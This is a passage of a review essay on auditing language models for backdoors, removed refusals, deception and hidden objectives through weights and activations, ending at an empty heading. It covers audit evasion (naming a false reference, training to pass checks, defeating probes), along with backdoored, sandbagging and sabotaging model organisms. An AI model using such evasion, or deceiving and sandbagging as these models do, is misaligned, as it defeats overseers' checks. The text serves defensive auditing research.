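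Across nine setups with backdoored language models, WeightWatch flagged 93–100% of responses to triggered prompts the first time the trigger appeared, and fewer than 1% of harmless ones. Khilar, citing the same work, gives the range as 56–100%. WeightWatch did less well on three models whose developers had trained them to forget a topic, detecting 36–95% of the questions about that topic.

One of the backdoored models refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Zhong and Raghunathan first looked for the trigger's effect in the activations alone, using a standard method for finding the patterns that vary most. This separated prompts with and without the trigger when the data included 313 triggered examples, but not when it included 10. A direction from ΔW separated them cleanly and could be found without any triggered examples. It was the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so an auditor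 who inspected only the top few would have missed it.

WeightWatch is mainly useful to an operator who can block a flagged response. A certifier can't use it before release to show that a model has no backdoor, because it reacts only when a triggered input arrives. But auditors can inspect the directions in advance by examining which texts activate them most. Zhong and Raghunathan did this for popular models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families, and found that fine-tuning had emphasised mathematics, emoji and, more surprisingly, prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They confirmed some of these findings in OLMo's public training data. This can reveal what a developer has not disclosed, but it gives no assurance about directions that nobody has interpreted.

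### Detecting that someone has removed a model's refusals

A hosting platform may want to know whether an uploader has stripped a model of its refusals. Users call this abliteration, and the usual method removes the model's ability to write along the refusal direction. Since each matrix loses the same output pattern, its ΔW has only one direction. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, therefore measures how much of the change is in the strongest direction:

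E₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

The σ's are the strengths of the directions. The audit averages E₁ over the output matrices in the middle layers. E₁ is 0.9 for the change with strengths 3 and 1, and it was 1.0 for an abliterated Qwen3 model that Hurtado compared with its parent.

A high E₁ shows that an edit is concentrated but not what it did, so the audit adds a signal from activations. It runs both models on harmful and harmless prompts and measures how far apart the activations for the two kinds of prompt are along the refusal direction. The activation gap ρ is the audited model's distance divided by the reference's. It is near 1 if refusal is intact and falls towards 0 as refusal disappears. The audit standardises −ρ and E₁ and adds them.

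Hurtado's registry contains 273 checkpoints (saved sets of weights), but the results come from only 94, made up of 57 models with their refusals removed and 37 benign edits, such as ordinary fine-tunes and merges of several models. The table uses AUROC, also called AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen model with its refusals removed scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For the other columns, Hurtado set the alarm threshold on some model families and tested it on a family left out.

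| Signal | AUROC | Stripped models detected | Benign models flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation gap ρ | 0.84 | 83% | 27% | 0.78 |
| Weight concentration E₁ | 0.90 | 72% | 11% | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.95 | 90% | 11% | 0.89 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of stripped models detected and the share of benign models passed. Combining ρ and E₁ works because they miss different cases. ρ can miss edits by tools that remove refusal along several directions at once, because it measures only one direction. It can also miss edits to models that reason before answering, because the decision to refuse may appear during the reasoning and ρ is measured only at the end of the prompt. E₁ remains high in both cases because the edits are still concentrated. However, E₁ is high for any concentrated edit, including one that makes a model safer, and ρ helps distinguish such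 edits from those that remove refusal.

An 11% false alarm rate is a serious limitation if few uploads have had their refusals removed. Suppose 10 of 1,000 have. The audit would catch about 9 of them and also flag about 109 of the 990 benign models, so only one flag in 13 would be correct. Hurtado therefore proposes that a flag should lead to a review, not a rejection. The false alarm rate might also be higher than 11%, because the 37 benign edits included no models fine-tuned to refuse more.

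In the most serious failure Hurtado identifies, an uploader who can choose the reference names the audited model itself, so ΔW is 0 and ρ is 1. This requires no training. Naming another stripped model as the parent also defeated the audit in both cases tested. Choosing the wrong reference by mistake does less harm. When Hurtado compared an abliterated model with the base version of Qwen3 instead of its true parent, the instruction-tuned version, E₁ fell from 1.0 to 0.77, but the audit still detected the abliteration.

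An owner can also defeat the audit by training the model specifically to look normal on both signals. Hurtado produced one such model with 1.5 billion parameters. It passed the audit and lost little of its general ability, but it gave unsafe answers to all 20 harmful test prompts. E₁ still revealed the edits in six ordinary fine-tunes, so the evasion seems to require deliberate effort.

### Recovering a trigger without running the suspect

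Khilar's method tries to identify a suspected backdoor's trigger from ΔW. The test models had learned to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer, but to agree with the user if the prompt began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:".

The method treats every token in the vocabulary as a candidate. It runs each token through the trusted parent, records the activations at the input of each early layer, multiplies them by ΔW, and uses the length of the result as the token's score for that layer. If fine-tuning trained the model to detect a token, that token should get an unusually high score. The method then standardises the scores against clean fine-tunes, takes each token's highest score across the layers it scans, and returns the top-scoring token with at least three letters. For "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from 49,152 candidates.

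The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Eight were in a model with 360 million parameters and six were in GPT-2-medium, which is about the same size. Khilar had fixed the formula before creating these triggers, which makes the result more convincing, although the 14 models contain only six different triggers. In a separate comparison on three backdoors, the method found all three triggers with standardisation and none without it.

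An investigator can act on even one token. In another six models, deleting the token from every prompt reduced the backdoor's average success rate from 100% to 5%. Further training on clean data, which many developers would try first, left the rate at 99% in a larger group of backdoored models.

As with refusal, the weights that contain traces of a backdoor may not be the ones that produce it. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to the parent's value, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts, so restoring suspicious weights does not prove that a developer has repaired the model. The method also identified the trigger in a model whose backdoor no longer worked. An auditor should treat the token it identifies as a possible trigger and test it by running the model in isolation.

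An attacker who knows which layers the method reads, or which formula it uses, can prevent it from identifying the trigger without weakening the backdoor. The method failed on all 16 models in one such experiment and all eight in another. In the second experiment, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places examined, so a method that returned a shortlist might have included it. Khilar has not measured how many false triggers such a shortlist would contain for clean models.

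Clean models can also look suspicious if their trainers used unusual settings. The original detection score flagged two of six clean models because their learning rate, the size of each training step, differed from that of the clean fine-tunes used for comparison. Rescaling ΔW removed both false alarms. The experiments are narrow, with one artificial task, a trigger in 12.5% of the training examples, and no model above half a billion parameters.

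### Adapters and the problem of scale

Adapters provide better evidence about larger models. An adapter is a small file of changes to a model whose original weights stay fixed, usually in a format called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The file is in effect ΔW, so the auditor doesn't need to subtract one set of weights from another and can use the publisher's copy of the base model as the reference.

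Several groups have trained classifiers to recognise poisoned adapters from their weights. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reduces each adapter to 20 numbers that describe the strength and shape of its changes, then trains a separate classifier for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Such classifiers need labelled examples, and Khilar notes that one published detector used 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. They only label an adapter as benign or poisoned, so an investigator still has to find the trigger.

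*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested whether such detection still works when the base model changes. The adapters turned Qwen models into filters that detect malicious prompts. Adding 25 poisoned examples to a training set of 546 made the 1.5-billion-parameter version label as harmless every malicious prompt that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". On prompts without this trigger, its accuracy stayed at about 95%.

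Lelle's weight test measures the size of the change in each matrix, adjusts for the matrix's dimensions, and calculates how much these sizes vary within the adapter. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the backdoor enlarged the changes in some MLP matrices, so the sizes varied more in poisoned adapters than in clean ones. The test separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the AUC fell to 0.65, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. The random numbers that start an adapter's training affected the weights more than the amount of poison did, so ordinary variation between adapters hid the backdoor's effect.

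The drop from 1.00 to 0.65 is a warning, but it doesn't precisely measure the effect of size, because the larger model's test set contained only four clean adapters and 19 poisoned ones, some of them trained on as few as three poisoned examples. The base model and the adapter's rank, which is the number of directions it can change in each matrix, also affect the results. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the same statistic scored only 0.56, although the average size of the changes separated the six adapters perfectly. Even on the original Qwen model, an alarm threshold set for adapters of rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. An auditor can read the rank from the adapter's file and calibrate for each rank and base model, but each calibration requires a collection of known clean and poisoned adapters.

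In the same study, a behavioural test transferred between models better than the weight test. It added various prefixes to malicious prompts and checked whether any made the filter classify the prompts as harmless. Thresholds set on the small Qwen model also worked on the larger one and on Llama. But the behavioural test depends on having a prefix that resembles the trigger. The original backdoor responded to almost any reference to an RFC, a type of internet standards document, but rarely to similar references to other standards. When none of the auditor's prefixes was close to the trigger, the AUC fell from 1.00 to about 0.92. On the small Qwen model, the weight test detected every adapter that the behavioural test missed in those cases, which is a good reason to use both.

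TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA, reached similar conclusions after several years of work on hidden triggers. Khilar quotes its finding that weight analysis works best on smaller models with reference sets available and "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) stresses the need for redundant defences. The programme moved from detecting triggers towards reducing the harm they can do, which seems sensible if detection will sometimes fail.

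### Language models as weight readers

Every method so far uses a formula chosen in advance, but a language model might notice anomalies that no formula covers. On 2 November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, which reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell from a small network's weights which computer game the network had learned to play. Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* reports that Astra also raised a small Qwen language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of the model's weights. The gain came mainly from fixing a fault that made the model repeat itself, not from new mathematical ability.

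The MIT report includes one negative result that bears directly on auditing. Astra received two copies of a language model with 270 million parameters and could not tell from the weights alone which copy had learned to agree with its user (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026, *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*).

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, then repeated and extended the experiments in three days. Their paper, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), confirmed that Astra could identify the games and that its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. But most of the information that identified the games was in the first layer, where a simple heatmap also shows a person which parts of the board matter. On three new games, Astra usually recovered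 the layout but missed the rules of behaviour, which are what an audit is usually about. In a game of Whac-A-Mole, for example, it described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them.

They also tested auditing directly. Astra had to identify which of two language models, each with 190 million parameters, was poisoned. It could read files but not run code. The poisoned model wrote gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared.

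| Task for Astra | Correct | Chance of doing at least as well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Model poisoned by later fine-tuning | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Adapter that always lies or runs a scam | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Adapter with a hidden trigger | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32 | 89% and 43% |

Goworek and colleagues say that 7 of 10 is not good evidence of doing better than chance. The 10 of 10 result also calls for caution, because every run compared the same two models and Astra gave the same reason each time. The runs show that Astra is consistent on this pair, not that it would succeed on ten different pairs. Astra's reason was that a few rarely used tokens had clearly changed during training in the poisoned model but not in the clean one. It took these tokens for the trigger, but they were probably traces of the gibberish. Astra did not find the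 real trigger or describe the behaviour correctly in any of the tasks.

The task was also easier than a real audit, because Astra knew that one of the two models was bad. Nusrat and Nusrat removed this advantage. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of one small network at a time, each with between 433 and 4,801 parameters and built to flag radiotherapy plans that need a physicist's attention. They also gave it the four rules that each network should follow. These rules served as a specification, so no reference model was needed.

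Claude named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks and repaired each of the 16, typically by changing three parameters. Most of the flaws made a network ignore one rule or apply an outdated threshold. Claude found only one of three hidden triggers. It judged only two of five healthy networks sound without the researchers pressing it for an answer, so its judgment is a poor basis for certification. Simple statistics on the weights found the same ignored rules and shifted thresholds, and running the networks on about 400,000 requests found every flaw. When a rule is exact enough to program, testing or proving that a network follows it makes more sense than asking a language model to read the weights.

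A language model can also learn the skill through training. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to answer questions such as "Does this model have dead neurons?" about small transformers. The training set contained about 4,400 transformers with harmless abnormalities and none with backdoors. The researchers then asked the Qwen model 13 such questions about each of 100 new transformers, half of them backdoored, and combined the answers into one suspicion score. On the standard type of backdoor, the score's AUROC was 0.93. At a threshold that caught 94% of the backdoored models, the score also flagged 20% of the clean ones.

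They compared this oracle with a formula designed around the attention matrices that the standard backdoor changes most. The figures are AUROCs from a test that mixed four types of backdoor.

| Type of backdoor | Formula | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Trained to avoid known formulas | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Uses a different part of the network | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Deliberately faint | 0.45 | 0.77 |

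The formula was slightly better on the backdoor it was designed for and useless on two others, while the oracle stayed well above chance on all four. The oracle's results would be more useful to an auditor who doesn't know which attack was used. But the transformers had only about 2,000 parameters. The oracle reads every row of every weight matrix as a separate token, and Kabra and colleagues expect this to become impractical beyond a few million parameters. Compressing the weights first might help, but nobody has shown that the signs of a backdoor would survive compression.

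### Models without a trusted parent

Comparing weights requires complete copies of both models, with the same architecture and their weights arranged in the same way. Evidence that one model is the parent of the other has to come from the parent's publisher, because whoever uploaded the suspect model could name a false parent. To calculate standardised scores, the auditor also needs several clean fine-tunes of the same parent. Khilar used as few as five, and they didn't have to be for the same task as the suspect model.

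The comparison also misses any flaw that the parent and child share, so even ΔW = 0 shows only that the child is as safe as its parent. Suppose the backdoored robot is the accepted parent, and a customer fine-tunes its distance weight from 0.2 to 0.19. Subtracting the parent's weights from the child's gives (−0.01, 0, 0, 0). The dangerous sticker weight of 2 is the same in both versions, so it cancels, and the audit finds only a small change that makes the robot more cautious.

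A frontier developer's new base model has no parent model to compare it with. The developer could offer a checkpoint from earlier in training, but the auditor would then have to establish that the checkpoint is sound, which is the original problem. Comparing the model with the random weights from the start of training doesn't help either, because ΔW would then contain everything the model has learned, with any backdoor mixed in among its ordinary abilities.

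Without a reference, the auditor can still apply some of the same tools directly to the model's weights. When Zhong and Raghunathan did this with WeightWatch, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. An auditor with a single new model would not know whether detection was reliable for that model. The weight oracle needs no reference either, but a model with 70 billion parameters is about 35 million times as large as the models it has processed.

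## Evidence from activations: probes, interventions and auditing trials

An auditor of a new frontier model may have no trusted parent model to compare it with and far too many weights to interpret, but can still run the model and record its activations. There are fewer activations than weights to examine. Google's Gemma 3 27B has about 27 billion weights but represents a token with only 5,376 numbers at each of its 62 layers. Activations can also contain information that the output doesn't. Seth and Sankarapu cite work by Yin and colleagues, who found that an internal sign of a reasoning model's intention to refuse dropped sharply partway through its reasoning, before it began its answer.

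Researchers look for hidden objectives in activations because nobody knows what such an objective would look like in the weights. A model that conceals something presumably has to represent it in its activations as it writes. If the activations contain the true answer while the model writes a false one, the auditor has evidence of deception that the text alone doesn't provide. Anthropic already reports internal evidence before release, such as readouts of whether Mythos 5.2 was aware of being tested.

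However, activations depend on the input, so an audit of activations covers only the inputs that the auditor runs, just like a behavioural test. On a floor without stickers, the backdoored warehouse robot has exactly the same activations as the original at every distance, even though its file contains the dangerous weight of 2.

### Training a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that an auditor trains on activations to predict whether the model represents a given thing. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained deception probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to give a false answer. At the last token of each answer, Kumar recorded the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. A standard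 statistical method, logistic regression, then finds a list of multipliers w and a constant b for the formula

probability of deception = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of activations at one layer. Suppose there are only two activations, with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. For h = (1, 0.2), the sum w·h + b is 1.3 and the probability is 79%. For h = (0.1, 0.6), the sum is −0.9 and the probability is 29%. On answers that Kumar had kept out of training, the best probe for each model had an AUROC of at least 0.998.

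Deception is harder for a probe to recognise in situations unlike its training examples. The best-known result comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that they trained probes on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions, and that the probes achieved AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on separate cases of strategic deception. Seth and Sankarapu describe the test cases as realistic concealment scenarios and report that the probes detected 95–99% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate.

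Even with these low error rates, most alarms would be false if deceptive models were rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 models are deceptive, and a probe classifies each model once, with 95% detection and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 95 deceptive models and 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct. Raising detection to 99% would barely change this figure, but cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. A clean result is much more likely to be correct than an alarm, because only 5 of the 98,906 models that pass are deceptive, or about one in 20,000.

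However, the published rates are for single responses, and an auditor can collect many from one model. In 1,000 responses, an honest model would set off about 10 alarms, while a model that deceived in 5% of its responses would set off about 57. The difference is easy to see, provided the probe detects deception and its false-positive rate is the same for every model.

### What a deception probe detects

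Kumar's data raise doubts about what the probe detects. In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had answered correctly despite being told to lie. The probe separated these examples from honest ones as well as it separated real lies, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998 in the 4-billion-parameter model. It may therefore detect the instruction to lie, whether or not the model lied. Kumar notes that it could also be detecting an intention to deceive that the model sometimes failed to carry out.

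The probes also transferred poorly. In the largest model, the probe for false factual answers had an AUROC of 0.460 on deception during role-play. On cases where the model contradicted its own estimated belief, the AUROC was 0.147, so far below 0.5 that the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. Changes of style, such as answering like a pirate or in Shakespearean English, reduced the largest model's probe to chance. Kumar fixed this by adding four styles to the training data, after which the average AUROC on four other styles was 0.983. The improvement shows that the probe can be made robust to changes of style, but it doesn't show robustness to new kinds of deception.

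Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, argue that no single probe will detect every type of deception. Their best universal probe improved the AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type could have improved it by 0.108. The larger figure comes from choosing the probes after seeing the results, but their experiments on synthetic data suggest that an auditor who knows the type in advance could get close to it. They recommend that organisations decide which threats matter and build a probe for each. This is sensible for monitoring, but an auditor searching for an unknown hidden objective may not know which probe to build.

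Jayabahu shows how a probe can pass every validation check and still measure the wrong thing. In the experiment, a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and has to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the answer the task calls for are therefore the same in conversations with allies and opposite in conversations with rivals. If the auditor trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, the training data cannot determine which of the two the probe has learned to detect.

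One Gemma model had learned through rewards to lie to rivals, and did so every time in the evaluation. Jayabahu trained a truth probe on the model's conversations with allies, and it had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A second probe, trained on both kinds of conversation, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was still there, although an auditor with only the first probe might conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth when it lied. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and because the prompt states the bit, it may only detect a leftover copy of the input.

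A comparison of two probes on a Llama model is more worrying for certification. Jayabahu trained one on conversations that used a particular system prompt and the other on conversations that used a reference prompt. Both classified new ally conversations perfectly, but on the same set of rival conversations, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

### Changing activations and comparing training stages

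A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. Activation patching tests whether the model uses it by replacing an internal value and observing the effect on behaviour. When an obstacle is five metres away, the original warehouse robot's activation h is 0.8 and its speed is 0.8 metres per second. When the obstacle is one metre away, both are 0. If an engineer gives the robot the one-metre input but overwrites h with 0.8, the robot drives towards the obstacle at 0.8 metres per second, which shows that h controls the speed.

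In a language model, the procedure for studying refusal might be as follows:

1. Run the model on a harmful request that it refuses.
2. Run it on a similar harmless request that it answers, and save the activations.
3. Run the harmful request again, but replace one component's activations with the saved ones.
4. Check whether the model still refuses, then repeat this for other components and other pairs of requests.

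Ablation is a simpler variant that removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero. Both methods require the auditor to change the computation while the model runs, so a recording of the activations is not sufficient. In Casper and colleagues' classification, de facto white-box access is enough, so the developer does not have to hand over a copy of the weights.

A negative result is hard to interpret. If either of two components can trigger a refusal by itself, replacing one at a time changes nothing, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that neither matters. A positive result needs a control, as in experiments that alter weights.

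In the third method, the auditor runs the same prompts through the model as it was before and after safety training and measures the same internal signal in both versions. If a probe for refusal has an AUROC of 0.60 before safety training and 0.97 after it (invented figures), the signal probably developed during that training. But it may not be related to safety, since the model also learned the typical wording of a refusal at that stage. A probe for the ability to recognise harmful requests could also be valid and show no increase, because the model may already have learned to recognise them from its pretraining text.

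### Games with a planted objective

To test whether these methods can find unknown problems, researchers play auditing games, in which one team plants a problem in a model and another tries to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025 and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

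According to Seth and Sankarapu, teams with interpretability tools did materially better than the team that had no access to the training data. Some or all of the difference may be due to data access rather than the tools. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a later test in which AI agents played the same game. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. A system that pooled the findings of many agents succeeded 42% of the time. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. Anthropic used this game while developing the agents, so they may succeed less often on other models.

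*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) recreated the model with Llama 3.3 70B. After training to conceal its objective, the new model almost never revealed it, even under techniques that had sometimes worked on the original. A sparse autoencoder gave a clue through one feature, which was active when the model added a country's population in brackets, recommended a film or urged the user to vote, all habits that the imaginary reward models favoured. But the feature normally responds to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers, who already knew what they were looking for, are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't.

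*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned this kind of game into a benchmark of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator could always chat with the model, and in each configuration it received one additional tool. The table gives its average success rates for some of the 13 configurations.

| Additional tool | Access | Behaviour identified |
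|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Many generated texts for the model to continue outside the chat format | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Many generated prompts that make the model write the user's next message | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Many generated opening words that the model's answer must start with | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Adding an "honesty" pattern to the activations | White-box | 22.3% |

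The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker concealment training. They made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator sometimes failed to use good evidence that a tool had revealed. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger model might get more from the tools.

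Even 58% makes auditing look easier than it is. The investigator could submit ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The investigator also knew that there was a behaviour to find. All 56 models had one, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the investigator would wrongly report a behaviour in a model that had none.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute game that included benign models. One team trained two models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and three benign models with distracting habits. Another team spent up to 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompting and deception probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly and judged all three benign ones to be sandbagging.

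The probes did better than the transcripts, and correctly indicated deception in one of the underperforming models across many tests. But harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, also triggered them. An auditor therefore can't assume that the false-positive rate from ordinary chat applies to every model, and counting alarms over a thousand responses would not fix this.

In a second phase, the auditors could also fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored full performance in both underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the benign ones too. The auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. To ensure that a capability test measures a model's full ability, this kind of training seems more useful than any of the detection methods.

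Anthropic's own trial went better, but the task was easier. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. A human auditor, given two hours to examine the results, classified all five models correctly. The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because the volume of transcripts obscured the clear evidence against the other two.

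Seth and Sankarapu cite AuditBench and the saboteur trial to show that auditors can already obtain narrow mechanistic evidence, but neither supports this very well. The best tools in AuditBench were black-box, and the saboteur trial succeeded because a person read transcripts of what the models did.

### Sparse autoencoders and the pragmatic turn

Sparse autoencoders seemed promising for audits because they don't require the auditor to know what to look for. A probe for deception needs labelled examples of it, while a sparse autoencoder produces a list of features that an auditor can browse for anything suspicious.

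Results from sparse autoencoders have mostly been disappointing. Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which the autoencoders did worse than linear probes on practical tasks, and a 2026 paper by Korznikov and colleagues that questions whether the autoencoders beat random baselines. Ronge and colleagues found that steering a model through individual features was brittle. DeLeeuw and colleagues reported that automatically labelled features did not work well for detecting deception. In March 2025, a Google DeepMind team published its own negative results and gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

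Seth and Sankarapu call the wider change a "pragmatic turn". Researchers, particularly at Google DeepMind, moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to using simpler methods that do a specific job, while Anthropic has remained more ambitious.

Sparse autoencoders and similar tools may still be useful for generating hypotheses. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent used interpretability tools to hypothesise that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by chatting with the model. A mistaken interpretation does little harm here, because the evidence is the model's behaviour. A mistake matters much more if the auditor finds no suspicious feature and treats this as evidence that the model is safe.

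### A pilot with six parts

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot in which a developer supplies internal evidence for a claim and an independent verifier tries to reproduce it. The table summarises its six parts.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1. Claim | The claim has the form "the model reliably does Φ in context C", and the verifier can check Φ on examples it controls |
| P2. Evidence | The developer supplies a linear probe, an activation-patching result and a before/after comparison, together with ordinary refusal rates |
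| P3. Floors | The verifier or another independent body sets minimum results in advance, which the contract may raise but not lower |
| P4. Reproduction | The verifier repeats each analysis with the developer's published code, inside sealed hardware that keeps the weights and training data private |
| P5. Budget | Both sides agree on a limit to the computation, such as one day on an H100 chip |
| P6. Publication | The verifier publishes a report whether or not it reproduces the results |

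Seth and Sankarapu's example of Φ is refusing to give detailed help with making biological weapons. The probe has to predict from the activations whether the model will refuse a prompt in this way. Patching has to identify components whose removal pushes the refusal rate below a threshold. The before/after comparison has to show that the relevant direction or circuit appeared during safety training. They hope that by 2028 a 72-hour audit could produce a machine-readable certificate with the results.

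Fixed budgets and compulsory publication are the strongest parts of the proposal. The budget prevents the verifier from searching indefinitely for a failure, and publication prevents a developer from withholding an unfavourable result. Both would improve behavioural audits too.

The claim form is much more restrictive than the paper's argument suggests. P1 excludes "The model has no hidden objective" because that is not a behaviour a verifier can check on a set of examples. The pilot could strengthen the evidence for a bounded claim about refusals, but Seth and Sankarapu already think behavioural tests can often support such claims. The pilot would only indirectly test the claims that motivated it.

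The proposed floors are also fairly low. They require an AUROC of at least 0.95, an ablation effect of at least 1.5 standard deviations of the refusal rate, and any increase between the two training stages. If the probe's scores for honest and deceptive responses were normally distributed with the same spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch only half the deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. If one model in 1,000 were deceptive and each model received one verdict at those rates, about 5% of alarms would be correct. If the refusal rate has a standard deviation of two percentage points, an ablation that lowers it from 96% to 93% meets the ablation floor. The AUROC floor also comes from work on deception, while the example claim is about refusal.

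### Reproducing the wrong measurement

Jayabahu's two probes show that a result can be reproducible without bearing on safety, which is the kind of fragile assurance that Seth and Sankarapu worry their own pilot might produce. A verifier who reran the developer's code on conversations with allies would confirm that both probes score perfectly, although one of them ranks the truth almost exactly backwards when the model lies. P1 offers some protection, because the verifier controls the test examples and could include conversations with rivals. The verifier could label those conversations because the true bit is known in Jayabahu's game, but would have no labelled examples of a hidden objective that nobody has seen.

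The pilot's three kinds of evidence protect against this only if they don't all fail together. For example, safety training might teach a model to recognise the typical wording of test prompts about weapons, and to refuse when it does. A probe could predict refusals from the signal this recognition produces in the activations, removing the signal would lower the refusal rate, and the signal would have appeared during safety training. All three kinds of evidence would agree, yet the model might still answer the same request if it were worded unusually.

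Current technology also limits this protection. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible in sealed hardware for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They describe full patching on models with more than 405 billion parameters as aspirational. They say the same of before/after comparisons, which require a base model that the developer may want to keep secret. For the largest models, the verifier might have little more than a probe. If the pilot can't make internal evidence reproducible enough, Seth and Sankarapu want governments to ask developers to support narrower claims. That condition is reasonable, but reproducing a probe's results wouldn't show what the probe measures.

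Developers would also have an incentive to train models to pass. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a developer could create a representation that a probe detects easily but that has no effect on the model's behavior in use. Kumar cites an experiment by Gupta and Jenner in which training against a probe reduced the probe's scores to chance while the model continued to deceive. The experiment evaluated only the probe used in training, so a new probe might still have found the signal. Jayabahu adds that some probes combining information from many tokens remained robust.

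After receiving the final model, a verifier should therefore train its own probes on examples the developer has not seen. P4 makes this harder by requiring the verifier to follow the developer's code and log any deviation. It would be better to require the verifier to reproduce the developer's probe and also train a new one.

Probes can also fail when nobody is trying to defeat them. Jayabahu cites a study of four models in which the average AUC outside the probe's original domain fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning that never targeted the probe. A certificate that reports a probe's score should therefore expire when the developer trains the model further.

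## Tying a certificate to the exact weights in use

An expiry rule is useful only if someone can tell that the model has changed, and users of a hosted model usually can't. *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026) points out that frontier releases carry no identifier tied to their contents, so "Model 4.5" may be a different model tomorrow than it is today. A provider may swap models to save money, for example by running a smaller or more heavily quantised model than it advertises (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*). If it does, or if an engineer deploys the wrong version by mistake, the certificate describes a different model from the one in use.

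### Hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, 256 bits long for the common SHA-256 function. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. If the auditor includes the hash of the weights in the certificate, anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hash and check that it matches.

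Changing a single weight changes about half the bits of the hash, in no predictable pattern. The hash is therefore very good for detecting a change, but it can't be used to tell whether the change is dangerous. Rescaling the warehouse robot's weights is harmless and flipping the sign of its bias is dangerous, yet both produce a hash that looks unrelated to the old one. Even saving the same four numbers in another file format changes the hash, so the certificate has to name the format.

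Developers can build a Merkle tree by hashing a large model in blocks, then hashing the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. With a million blocks, a developer can prove that one block is part of the model behind that root by sending the block and about 20 hashes.

A hash works well for a model that people download. But a customer who uses a model over the internet never sees the file, so the provider could display the certified hash and run different weights.

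### Commitments

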